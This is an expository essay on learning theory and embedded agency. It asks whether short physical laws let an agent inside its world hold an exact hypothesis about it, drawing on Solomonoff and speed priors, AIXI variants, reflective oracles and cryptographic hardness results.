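# Whether simple physical laws make an embedded agent's world realizable

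## What does it mean for an agent's world to be realizable?

In learning theory, a world is *realizable* for an agent if one of the hypotheses the agent starts with describes that world exactly. Theorists rely heavily on this condition when they study Bayesian agents, which give a probability to each of many hypotheses and revise those probabilities as evidence comes in. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of learning agents, said on the podcast AXRP that virtually all theoretical work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by acting and collecting rewards) assumes realizability.

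Assuming realizability does little harm when the agent is outside a small world, like a person playing a video game. The assumption becomes doubtful when the agent is physically part of the world it is trying to learn about, because it is hard to see how an exact description of the agent and everything else in that world could fit inside the agent. The description might not need much room, since physics seems to run on a few short laws. Whether this solves the problem depends on what it takes to have a hypothesis, and the example of a coin can introduce most of the terms needed to discuss that.

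### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose an agent watches someone flip a coin repeatedly and tries to predict the next flip. It assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has some fixed but unknown chance p of landing heads. Each value of p is a *hypothesis*, meaning a rule that gives a probability to every sequence of observations the agent might receive. (If the agent also acts, the rule gives those probabilities for each course of action.) The *hypothesis class* is the set of all hypotheses the agent allows for, here all values of p from 0 to 1. The *prior* is how the agent spreads its belief over the class before the first flip, and we assume this agent spreads it evenly.

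After each flip, a Bayesian agent multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the result under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If the agent starts with an even prior, p = 0.9 has three times the weight of p = 0.3 after a single head. To forecast the next flip, the agent averages the values of p by their current weights. With an even prior, this average follows Laplace's rule, which gives a probability of heads of (h+1)/(N+2) after h heads in N flips. That is 1/2 before any flip, about 0.67 after seven heads in ten flips, and about 0.70 after 700 heads in a thousand. If the coin has a fixed bias, the forecast converges to it.

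### What realizability guarantees

The definition of realizability requires a hypothesis that describes the world exactly, which is a strong requirement but still allows the world to be random. A hypothesis describes a random world exactly if it gives the correct probability of every outcome, even if it doesn't predict which outcomes will occur.

Game theorists call the same condition a *grain of truth*. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who begin an endlessly repeated game with private beliefs about one another's strategies. In the discussion-paper version, a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent has chosen. Players with such beliefs eventually predict the course of the game accurately.

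A tiny prior probability is enough because the agent's overall forecast ξ is a weighted sum that includes the true world μ with some weight w. The probability ξ gives to any finite sequence x of observations is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the true probability, ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x), however long the sequence. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, applies this to a world without chance, where μ(x) = 1 for the observations that actually occur. Whenever the agent's best guess is wrong, it had given the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so each mistake at least halves ξ(x). Since ξ(x) cannot drop below w, an agent that gave the true world one chance in a million will make fewer than twenty mistakes over its whole life.

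For worlds with chance in them, the corresponding result is the *merging-of-opinions theorem*, proved by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, state it for an agent with a fixed policy, which is a fixed rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. If the inequality above holds, then with probability one the agent's forecast converges to the truth in *total variation*, meaning that the largest gap between the forecast and true probabilities of any event, however far in the future, shrinks to zero. This holds even if the world never settles into a steady pattern and contains other agents who are still learning.

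The guarantee is limited because the policy is the same on both sides of the comparison. The agent learns only what will happen if it keeps acting as it does. Leike points out that it learns the value of its own actions but not of the actions it never takes, and *Exploration Potential (2016)* adds that its model of the environment need not converge to the truth. For example, an agent that only ever plays the left of two slot machines will learn that machine's odds but may stay wrong about the right one forever, even though its class contained the correct odds for both from the start.

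Laplace's even prior covers a continuum of biases, so it gives each exact bias a probability of zero, and the inequality fails. Leike notes that no forecaster can merge in the full sense with every biased coin. Laplace's rule merges with them only in a weaker sense, in which forecasts for any fixed number of flips ahead become right but forecasts about the infinite future need not. An agent that allowed only the 101 biases in whole percentages would have a grain of truth in the strict sense if the coin's bias was one of them.

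The theorem requires slightly less than exact membership in the class. It is enough that the agent assigns positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive. This condition is called *absolute continuity*, and *Merging and testing opinions (2014)* describes it as essentially necessary too. Leike gives what amounts to an example, in which a coin lands heads two times in three until the first tail and is fair from then on. An agent convinced that the coin is always fair has no correct hypothesis, yet its forecasts are perfect after the first tail. The exception is narrow, since the agent's forecasts become correct only because the coin becomes fair.

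### Realizable for whom?

The definition of realizability does not involve simplicity. A coin that alternates between heads and tails forever is a very simple world, but it is not realizable for Laplace's agent, because every hypothesis in that agent's class treats the flips as independent. (The agent's forecast approaches one half and stays near it; other misspecified priors, meaning priors that leave out the truth, do much worse.) If the hypothesis "the flips alternate" is added to the class with positive weight, the same world becomes realizable. A world that reads its observations off a list of a billion random digits is about as complex as a finite list allows, but it is realizable for an agent whose class includes that list.

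Realizability is thus a relation between a world and a class of hypotheses, so we can't tell whether a simple universe is realizable until we specify the class. The class must also be one that the agent could have, and being part of the world makes this requirement hard to meet.

### Why an embedded agent seems too small

An *embedded agent* is a physical part of the world it reasons about. The term comes from Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees through a screen and acts on through a controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside her environment. She has no clean boundary with it, is smaller than it, and is made of the same kind of parts.

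They argue that Emmy's world is not among her hypotheses because an exact model of it would have to include everything in it, including every detail of Emmy herself. Her model of herself alone would then be as big as she is. If Emmy can store n bits and her model records the world part by part, a full record of her own state uses all n bits and leaves none for the rest of the universe.

Kosoy reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. An agent has to extract predictions from its hypotheses, compare those predictions with what it sees, and plan, so each hypothesis must take less computation than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent, so an exact prediction of the world would include a prediction of whatever the agent is about to compute, which in general takes at least as much computation as the agent uses. Kosoy said on AXRP that the agent is "too big to fit into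 its own hypothesis space". She also presented the point as a paradox, in which nobody can give an agent a reliable prediction of its own next action because the agent might hear the prediction and do the opposite.

### Length and cost

Demski and Garrabrant's argument is about how much memory a model takes up, whereas Kosoy's is about how much computation it takes to use one. The two arguments sound alike, and people often confuse them.

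The standard measure of room is *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object or a probability distribution. A record of a million flips that strictly alternate has a very small description length, because one line of code prints it. A record of a million flips of a fair coin almost certainly has a description length close to a million bits, since no program does much better than to quote the record in full. (The choice of programming language shifts these figures, but only by a constant that does not depend on the object.)

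*Computational requirements* are the time and memory needed to get predictions from a description. For example, the hypothesis that one's chess opponent always plays a perfect move has a short description. A competent programmer could write, in a page or two, a program that lists the legal moves, follows every line of play to its end, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. No computer anyone could build could run that program from the opening position, so an agent could write the hypothesis down without being able to tell which move it predicts.

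The *Solomonoff prior* weights programs by length and ignores their running time. To define it, imagine feeding a universal computer a program chosen by coin flips. Any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), and the prior probability of a sequence x is the sum of these weights over all the programs whose output begins with x. A program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight, but taking a trillion years per prediction doesn't reduce a program's weight at all. (Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior instead divides each program's weight by its running time.) The class behind the Solomonoff prior contains every world that a program can generate, including random worlds. For a world without chance whose shortest program is K bits long, the earlier limit on mistakes means that the agent makes at most K wrong guesses in its whole life.

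Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI plans its actions with a version of this prior, but AIXI's own behaviour is not computable, so even this large class leaves out any world that contains another AIXI, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. Adding the missing hypothesis does not solve the problem in general. When two agents predict each other, adding a hypothesis to one agent's class changes how that agent acts, and the other agent's class may not include the new behaviour. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) avoids this circularity with *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the device, and that answer at random where a definite answer would produce a contradiction. With these oracles, an agent's class can include worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. Meulemans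 and colleagues have since extended the method to agents that count themselves as part of the world they predict.

So the paradox about self-prediction does not by itself rule out realizability. But these agents have unlimited processing power, as Demski and Garrabrant say of the earlier constructions, and no physical agent does. Emmy still faces the difficulties of space and computation.

The *simple-laws reply* addresses the objection that an embedded agent is too small to hold an exact model of its world. It starts from Demski and Garrabrant's concession that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions while inferring their consequences only very approximately. According to the reply, if the laws and starting state of the universe are short enough to write down, an exact description of the universe can fit inside a small agent, and a prior like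 Solomonoff's already gives that description some weight. The true world would then be among the agent's hypotheses, and so realizable, even if nobody could ever run the description as a program.

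## If only the length of a description mattered, would the world be realizable?

The simple-laws reply is strongest if we pretend that an agent has unlimited computing power and can immediately work out everything that follows from a description. Demski and Garrabrant would accept this assumption. They side with a theorist against her programmer colleague, who complains that nobody could ever run her model, because a model can explain something without anyone running it. They object to AIXI because its definition requires an agent much bigger than the world it learns about. According to the simple-laws reply, an agent doesn't have to be that big, so the first question is whether a part of the world must be smaller than a description of the whole.

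### A part can be longer than the whole

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a toy universe made of a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every tick, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so the complete physics of this universe is a list of eight bits, one for each pattern. In order from pattern 111 down to 000, the bits are 01101110, which is the decimal number 110 written in binary.

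Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation given the right starting row. Some starting rows therefore give rise to agents, and an agent with a billion bits of memory could store more than a hundred million copies of the law of its universe.

This comparison is a little unfair, because the starting row is part of the description too. If the row had to specify the agent cell by cell, the full description would be at least as long as the agent. But the row could instead encode a short program that doesn't refer to the agent and runs every possible program in turn, giving each a few more steps on every round. That program would eventually run every agent that any program can implement. Some of those agents can't be described in fewer than billions of bits, even though a few pages might be enough to describe the whole universe they live in.

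The same thing happens with whole numbers. A one-line program prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, and its output includes every billion-digit number, nearly all of which have no description much shorter than themselves. The part takes longer to describe than the whole because we have to say which part we mean. (An agent that wants to locate itself in its world needs those extra bits, but they are a separate cost from the length of the laws.)

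So being part of the world does not make an agent smaller than the world's description. Demski and Garrabrant's worry about Emmy's model of herself applies to a part-by-part record, but programs of very different lengths can behave identically. Suppose Emmy runs a long program A, and a much shorter program A′ always does the same thing. A description of the world that uses A′ in place of A still describes everything that happens exactly, and A may be easily long enough to contain it.

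A program can even refer to its own full text without holding a second copy. A quine, which is a program that prints its own text, does this by storing a template once and using it twice. Demski and Garrabrant use this technique in a puzzle about an agent that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent's code and the universe's code refer to each other, and the universe's code is only a few lines long, so the agent has a complete and exact description of its world. The agent searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and with enough time it finds a valid proof that if it takes the ten dollars, it gets nothing. It then takes the five, so the condition "if it takes the ten dollars" is false, which makes the proved statement true. The agent had room for the full description of its world, but it still chose the smaller bill because of how it reasoned about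 what followed from that description.

### What an exact description would contain

An exact description of a physical universe has to include its laws, their constants and its starting state. The laws look short. In compact notation, the equations of general relativity and of the Standard Model of particle physics fit on a page or two. A program would have to spell out what the notation means, and nobody has yet combined the two theories, but there is no sign that the resulting program would be enormous.

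The Standard Model has about 25 constants that it doesn't predict, so physicists have to measure them. Writing each to ten decimal digits would take about 830 bits. That isn't much, but the exact values may need more than ten digits. If a constant's digits go on forever without a pattern, no finite program can specify it exactly. The agent would then be in much the same position as Laplace's agent, whose prior gave every exact bias of the coin a probability of zero. The reply works only if the constants have exact values that some short program can compute.

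Chance need not make a hypothesis long, because the hypothesis only has to give each outcome the correct probability. Quantum mechanics predicts only probabilities for most measurements, but a hypothesis doesn't have to list how each one turned out, just as the law that a coin is fair takes one line however many flips there are. Demski and Garrabrant explain that in the Solomonoff prior, the first part of the universal computer's random input can be a program that makes the computer use the rest as a source of chance. Only the program counts towards the length of the hypothesis.

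The starting state is the most doubtful item. The early universe was very nearly uniform, with its density varying by about one part in a hundred thousand. According to the theory of inflation, which many cosmologists accept, these variations began as quantum fluctuations. If so, they are chance outcomes and the description doesn't have to list them. But nobody knows for certain that inflation happened, or what came before it if it did.

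If the universe instead began in one particular arrangement with no pattern, describing the observable part would take something like 10^80 bits, even at one bit per atom. A hypothesis could be short again if it treated that arrangement as a random draw from some simple distribution. But if there was no random draw, it isn't clear that there is any correct probability for the hypothesis to match.

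The reply therefore includes a reasonable guess about cosmology, which we accept below for the sake of argument. We also assume that the full description is 1,000 bits long, which is probably too low but makes the arithmetic easy.

### What a short description is worth to an outside observer

Ray Solomonoff, who devised the prior, proved in 1978 that a predictor using it learns any world with a short description quickly. Suppose that observations arrive one bit at a time. Before each bit, the predictor gives some probability to its being a 1, and the true law gives a probability that may be different. Take the difference between the two, square it, and add up these squares over the whole of time. If the shortest program for the true law is K bits long, the expected total is at most

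(ln 2 / 2) × K,

which is about 347 for a law of 1,000 bits.

The proof starts from the inequality ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x), where w = 2^(−K) is the weight of the true law μ. Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the predictor's log-probability for the data is never more than K ln 2 below the true law's, however much data there is. A forecast that is off by d adds at least 2d² to the expected gap between the two, so the expected sum of the squared errors is at most (K ln 2)/2.

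A forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total. With a limit of 347, the expected number of forecasts that are off by at least 0.1 is therefore at most about 34,700. At one bit per second, these would take up less than ten hours even if the predictor runs forever, though they needn't all come at the beginning. The limit doesn't depend on the size or age of the universe, or on how long the law would take to run as a program.

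The results are weaker for agents that act as well as predict. Demski and Garrabrant report that if AIXI randomizes its actions somewhat, it eventually does as well as possible in any world that a program can generate, whether or not that world involves chance. In all these results, though, the agent is outside the world it learns about, like Alexei with his video game.

### Putting the predictor inside

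No program can compute the Solomonoff predictor's forecasts. If one could, a slightly longer program could compute each forecast and print whichever bit had the lower predicted probability. The output would be a world that a program generates, so it would be in the predictor's class, and the predictor could make only a limited number of mistakes in it. But the predictor would be wrong about every bit, which is a contradiction.

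A universe that an ordinary program generates therefore contains no Solomonoff predictor. If we added one, the universe would generally stop being computable once events in it depended on the predictor's forecasts, and it would then fall outside the predictor's class. For example, a world where every bit is the opposite of the one the predictor expects can be described in one line of English, but no program generates it.

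The same trick works against any computable predictor. It gives a world where all the predictor's guesses are wrong, and the program for that world is only a few lines longer than the program for the predictor. Every simple computable predictor therefore fails completely in some simple world. A particular computable agent can still have its own world in its class, since its designer may have put the right hypothesis there, but no computable agent's class includes every simple world. The reply relied on Solomonoff's prior to provide a class that includes them all, so that the true world would be in it just because its laws are short.

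### Joint AIXI

AIXI avoids part of the difficulty because its hypotheses take the agent's actions as given and predict only what it will observe in response. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct way of making AIXI embedded, which they call *joint AIXI*. Its hypotheses are programs that must produce both the agent's actions and its observations in a single sequence.

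None of these hypotheses is exactly right, because joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can generate. The world therefore isn't realizable, so the standard guarantees don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter instead treat the actions as though an adversary had chosen them, and ask whether the agent can still learn how the rest of the world responds if that response follows a simple rule.

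Joint AIXI can fail even in a world about as simple as a world can be, where the agent outputs a bit and gets the same bit back. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the next bit matching keeps falling below 1 by at least some fixed margin, however long it has been watching, so the probability it gives to the whole series of correct responses goes to zero. Ordinary AIXI does not have this problem, because "the response copies the action" is one of its hypotheses and keeps a fixed share of the weight. Joint AIXI has no hypothesis that consists of the copying rule alone. Each of its programs has to account for the actions too, and no program can generate the sequences of actions that cause the failure.

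Some programs stop printing or get stuck, so the probabilities joint AIXI gives to the possible next symbols add up to less than one. But Wyeth and Hutter show that if the agent rescales these probabilities at each step to add up to one, it can learn any deterministic environment that a program can generate. The probability the agent gives to the correct next observation approaches one, whatever actions the adversary picks.

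An agent can therefore learn a simple environment even when no hypothesis in its class correctly describes the agent itself. This helps the reply somewhat, but the result applies only in the limit and gives no figure comparable to 347. Wyeth and Hutter also think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, as our universe seems to, but they haven't ruled this out. Their negative result may be too pessimistic, though, because Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never choose the ones that cause the failure.

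### Reflective oracles

If we want the agent's behaviour to be among its own hypotheses, we need a larger class. We could enlarge it by adding an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. But an agent that can consult an oracle about ordinary programs may behave in ways no ordinary program could reproduce. Predicting this agent then takes a stronger oracle, and predicting agents that use the stronger oracle takes one stronger still.

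Reflective oracles stop this escalation, since the machines they answer questions about can consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given machine, with a given history, will output a 1 with probability greater than some number p. A machine might ask about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this problem with a "liar" machine, which queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting a 1 is greater than one half. It outputs a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no, so either answer would be false if the oracle always gave it.

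The solution is to let the oracle answer at random when the machine's true probability is exactly p. Suppose the oracle answers the liar by flipping a fair coin. The liar then outputs a 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the rule allows a random answer. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to rock-paper-scissors. You lose if your opponent can predict your move, but if you pick each move at random a third of the time, knowing this doesn't help your opponent.

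Suppose the agent's hypothesis class consists of all machines that can query the reflective oracle. This class includes every world that an ordinary program can generate. The agent's overall forecast is a weighted average of all these machines' forecasts. A machine in the class can produce that average, and can also produce the behaviour of an agent that plans with it. A world that contains the agent is then in the agent's own class, and therefore realizable, as long as the machines can also implement the rest of that world.

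The limit on errors also holds here. Meulemans and colleagues show that the predictor's total expected loss, which measures how far its log-probabilities fall short of the true law's, is at most the length in bits of the shortest machine that generates the world, including the agent. This is the best available support for the simple-laws reply, because it means that short laws help an agent inside the world in the same way they help an observer outside it.

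Including the agent may not add much to the length either. Meulemans and colleagues treat each hypothesis as a whole universe, with a single law for what the agent does and what it observes. A program for the agent and a program for its surroundings can share code, so one program for both may be much shorter than two separate ones, for example when the surroundings contain similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the Solomonoff prior always favours some universes of this kind, and that there is no upper limit on how strongly it can favour them.

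They also propose another oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions only about the agent's own overall forecast. They designed it because, when a machine runs forever without producing an output, a reflective oracle can arbitrarily assign the missing probability to 0 or 1, which affects the forecast. The new oracle leaves the missing probability out. The tradeoff is that all the agents have to use the same prior and can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a finite number of steps ahead, and only approximately.

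Realizability doesn't guarantee good decisions even in this setting. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to converge to the best policy by its own standards, even though its class contains the true universe. Their example depends on an unfortunate choice of the programming language used to measure description length. It builds on earlier work about dogmatic priors. An agent with such a prior may never depart from some routine because it is so sure that doing so would be disastrous. Agents avoid this failure if they plan increasingly far ahead and make their calculations increasingly accurate.

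The main weakness of the approach is that it needs a reflective oracle. Wyeth and Hutter think that reflective oracles may be underappreciated, because a program can approximate one by making guesses that converge to its answers. But the program generally can't tell how close its guesses are, and Wyeth and Hutter consider the demand for unlimited computation a serious limitation. Another difficulty is that a universe with ordinary computable laws, though in the enlarged class, contains no device that gives a reflective oracle's exact answers, and so no agent that uses one. Such an agent could be embedded only if the oracle were part of the physics.

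### Limits that hold whatever the laws are

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves that no universe can contain an intellect like the one Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined, for which nothing would be uncertain. An agent with an exact description of its world and unlimited computing power sounds like such an intellect.

Wolpert studies *inference devices*, his term for anything in the universe that we can set up with a question and that gives a yes-or-no answer. Examples include a person, a telescope with its operator, and a computer that forecasts the weather. A device infers a quantity if, for every value the quantity could have, we can set up the device so that it correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. The answer has to be correct in every possible history of the universe in which we set up the device that way.

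For every device, there is something it can't infer. For example, no device can correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" Answering "yes" is wrong because the device didn't answer "no", and answering "no" is wrong because it did. The argument uses no physics, so it applies even to a finite, deterministic universe and to devices more powerful than any computer. Building a second device to answer the questions the first can't doesn't help, because the two together form a larger device, which also has a question it can't answer.

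Wolpert also proves that two devices can't both infer each other if we can set up each one independently of the other. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice will answer "yes", and ask Alice whether Bob will answer "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them is wrong.

These theorems rule out less than they might seem to. Realizability requires only correct probabilities, not the guaranteed correct answers that Wolpert requires. A reflective oracle answers at random when asked about the liar machine, so one half is the exact probability of each of the machine's two possible actions. Wolpert also rejects an older claim that a prediction about a person can never account for the effect of that person hearing it. He points out that control engineers deal with this kind of feedback successfully. For example, you may well take an umbrella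 even after hearing me predict that you will. Kosoy's paradox about self-prediction arises only for an agent that would respond to the prediction by doing the opposite.

### What survives when computation is free

Whether the reply works with unlimited computation depends on what counts as computation. If it means running ordinary programs for as long as we like, the reply shows that an exact description of the world could fit inside the agent, but short laws alone don't guarantee that the world is in the agent's hypothesis class. The full Solomonoff predictor can't exist in a computable world, and any computable substitute leaves out some simple worlds, possibly including the agent's own.

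The reply succeeds if computation includes consulting a reflective oracle. The agent's class then includes every world that a machine with the oracle can generate, even worlds that contain the agent, and a short law guarantees that the agent's total prediction loss will be small. Demski and Garrabrant's worry about size is no longer an obstacle. But this version of the reply applies to agents that can't exist under ordinary computable laws, and the short laws that made the reply attractive seem to be ordinary computable laws.

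## Does it matter that the agent cannot run the short description?

Agents with reflective oracles immediately know everything that follows from a description. An agent made of ordinary matter has limited computing power, so it could hold an exact description of its world and never manage to compute a prediction from it. A defender of the simple-laws reply might call this a practical matter. The definition of realizability includes no limit on computing time, so the world is realizable if the description is in the agent's memory and has some weight.

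That is correct under the definition. But theorists want realizability for the guarantee that comes with it, which applies to the overall forecast ξ, an average of all the hypotheses' forecasts. The guarantee doesn't cover the forecasts of an agent that can't compute this average or something close to it. The question is therefore how much an agent loses if it has the right description but not enough time to use it.

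### Charging for time

One way to include time in description length is to limit how long the program can run. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) defines the *time-bounded description length* K^t(x) as the length of the shortest program that produces x within t steps, where t can depend on the length of x. Lowering the limit can only rule out programs, so K^t(x) never decreases as t shrinks.

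In chess, a description that is fast enough to use can be much longer than the shortest one. The short program for perfect play is far too slow to use. For positions with at most seven pieces, programmers have stored the results of perfect play in tables, where a computer can look them up almost instantly. The tables take up more than fifteen terabytes, even though the short program determines every entry in them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from machine learning. AlphaZero learned board games from only the rules and a training procedure, which are both short, but the resulting neural network is large.

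An agent big enough to hold the laws of its world may still not have room for a description it can use. If each prediction has a deadline, the agent needs a description that runs fast enough to meet it, and the shortest such description may be far bigger than the agent.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure without a fixed deadline, which *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) lists among the most prominent of its kind. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write it as

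Kt(x) = the minimum over programs p of |p| + log₂ t(p, x),

where |p| is the length of the program in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to produce x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

This exchange rate comes from the time a search takes. Suppose we search in phases for a program that produces x. In phase i, we run every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. A program then finishes in the first phase whose number is at least |p| + log₂ t(p, x). Each phase takes slightly more than twice as long as the one before, so Kt(x) is roughly the logarithm of the time it takes to find x by trying every program.

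Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* is based on this search. In *The New AI*, he starts from the postulate that all the outputs no program can produce within t steps should together get a probability at most inversely proportional to t. Filan and colleagues study a close relative of his prior, in which each program that produces x adds 2^(−|p|)/t(p, x) to the probability of x. (In Schmidhuber's own version the length counts double, so a program adds roughly 2^(−2|p|)/t(p, x).)

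We can measure the effect on the guarantee by counting an agent's loss in bits. An agent that gives probability q to what actually happens loses log₂(1/q) bits, so it loses one bit when it gives a coin flip even odds. In a world without chance, an agent with the prior of Filan and colleagues loses at most |p| + log₂ t bits in total, where |p| is the length of the true program in bits and t is its running time so far. Suppose the program is 1,000 bits long and the agent makes a million yes-or-no observations. If the program takes n³ steps to produce n observations, the running time adds about 60 bits, and the agent loses at most 1,060. If it takes 2^n steps, the running time adds a million bits, which is as much as the agent would lose by giving every observation even odds.

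Filan and colleagues prove a general version of this for worlds that a program can generate in *polynomial time*, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If such a world involves no chance, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of n. If it does involve chance, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true law can grow faster, but this extra loss per observation still shrinks to zero.

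How heavily a speed prior would penalize our universe may depend on what kind of computer we use to define the prior. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe has performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang. The base-2 logarithm of this number is just under 400, so the prior would treat a 1,000-bit description as if it were about 1,400 bits long, which is a small penalty. But Lloyd was counting quantum operations. The known methods for exactly simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer generally take a time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. With those methods, the penalty would grow in proportion to the number of particles, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms.

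A more basic problem is that an agent that uses a speed prior has to compute it. Filan and colleagues prove that no program can do this in polynomial time, even approximately. The proof is the trick from the previous section with a time limit added: if a program could do it, we could use that program to generate, also in polynomial time, a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every bit. A predictor that succeeds in every world of a certain difficulty has to be more difficult to compute than those worlds. (Filan and colleagues mention that Vladimir Vovk had avoided this in 1989 by fixing a time limit for the worlds in advance. His predictor does run in polynomial time, but there are worlds beyond the limit that it can't predict.)

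If the observed sequence takes only polynomial time to generate, a program can compute Schmidhuber's version for that sequence in polynomial time too. But the upper bound that Filan and colleagues derive for the computing time contains a factor of 2^(2|p|), where |p| is the length in bits of the program that generates the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program, this factor is about 10^602. The time grows slowly with the number of observations, but it is impossibly long from the start because the agent has to find the program before it can run it.

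### Worlds with and without shortcuts

Some long histories can be predicted quickly. Two bodies that orbit each other under Newton's law of gravity follow ellipses. To predict where they will be on a future date, an astronomer works out what fraction of an orbit will have passed and then solves Kepler's equation, which takes a computer a few rounds of approximation. Predicting a billion years ahead takes hardly more work than predicting a day ahead, although the astronomer has to know more precisely how long each orbit takes. Simulating the bodies minute by minute for a billion years would take more than 500 trillion steps.

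The cellular automaton Rule 110 has no such shortcut in general. It can carry out any computation, so a method that jumped straight to any later row would also let us jump to the end of any other computation. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns ruled this out in 1965 with their *time hierarchy theorem*, which shows that some problems a computer can solve in a given number of steps can't be solved by any program in substantially fewer. The theorem still allows shortcuts in particular cases. For example, a row of only 0s stays that way forever, so we can predict any later row without computing the ones in between.

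A world could consist of a thousand identical computers, each working on a separate problem that has no shortcut, with the agent as one of them. To predict what the other 999 will display in an hour, the agent would have to do 999 hours of computing in less than an hour. If it gave up its own work, it could keep pace with one of the others, but it would get the answer no sooner than that computer did. The agent would face this limit even if the description were short, with each program only a few lines long.

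The agent may not need to predict all this, since a hypothesis only has to give probabilities for the agent's own observations. If the agent never looks at the other screens, it doesn't matter what they display. But if the agent could look at any screen, an exact hypothesis would have to cover what the agent would see on each one.

### A million bits from a short program

We can calculate the loss in an example with a cryptographic generator, a program that stretches a short random *seed* into a long sequence that looks random. Phones and websites use such programs to encrypt messages. Suppose the program is 1,000 bits long, the seed is 128 bits long, and an agent watches the generator output a million bits, one at a time.

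This world is easy to predict for an agent with the Solomonoff prior and unlimited computing power. The program and seed together take 1,128 bits, ignoring a few bits for joining them. The prior therefore gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−1128), so the agent loses at most 1,128 bits in total. If it already knows the program and is unsure only about the seed, it loses at most 128 bits. Each output bit rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so after 150 bits almost certainly only one is left, and the agent can predict the other 999,850 bits without error.

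But to do this, the agent has to search 2^128 seeds, which would take a billion computers, each testing a trillion seeds per second, about eleven billion years. A feasible agent would need a faster method, and cryptographers design generators so that there isn't one. They require that no polynomial-time test can tell the output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Finzi and colleagues explain that this is equivalent to requiring that no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance.

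Finzi and colleagues also calculate that if no feasible test has an advantage of more than ε, any polynomial-time model loses more than n − 2 − nε bits on an n-bit output, averaged over the possible seeds. For a million bits and an advantage of one in a billion, that is about 999,998 bits. The feasible agent loses about one bit per symbol, the same as if it ignored everything it had seen and always gave a probability of one half.

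Evaluating the correct hypothesis nevertheless takes little compute, since a phone can run the generator in a moment. Finzi and colleagues note that the time-bounded description length of the output stays close to the length of the seed if we take the generator as given. Including the generator brings it to about 1,128 bits. If producing the output takes a billion steps, Levin's measure adds another 30 bits. An agent with a speed prior would therefore lose fewer than 1,200 bits, but the search in phases would take more than 10^348 steps to find the program. The agent has enough compute to evaluate each hypothesis by itself, but not to go through all of them, as computing ξ generally requires.

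Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse for typical inputs. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly" hard to compute on average, which means that every feasible algorithm gets it wrong for at least a small but non-negligible share of strings. So if one-way functions exist, no feasible agent can always work out the length of the shortest quick description of its observations.

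The figure of 999,998 bits also assumes that a particular generator with a 128-bit seed is secure. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it is about what happens as seeds get longer. Cryptographers have good reasons to trust the generators in common use, but they haven't proved them secure.

The problem remains even if the world's laws involve chance. If a quantum measurement selects the seed, the true law gives each seed a probability of 2^(−128), and the first bits of the output really are unpredictable. But after a few hundred bits, the correct probability for the next bit is almost certainly 0 or 1, while the feasible agent still assigns one half. The agent may be wise to treat the output as noise, but then its model no longer describes its world exactly.

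### Are Bayesians certain that the world is cheap?

Kosoy's main argument against realizability starts from the agent's limited computing power. Such an agent, she said on AXRP, can only use probability distributions that take limited computing power to evaluate. Being unsure which distribution is correct doesn't remove this limit, because averaging them gives another distribution that the agent also has to compute. The agent therefore assigns all its probability to worlds that take limited computing power to predict. Kosoy calls this a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", and she thinks the belief is false. Evidence can't correct it, because Bayes' rule only shifts probability among hypotheses that already have some.

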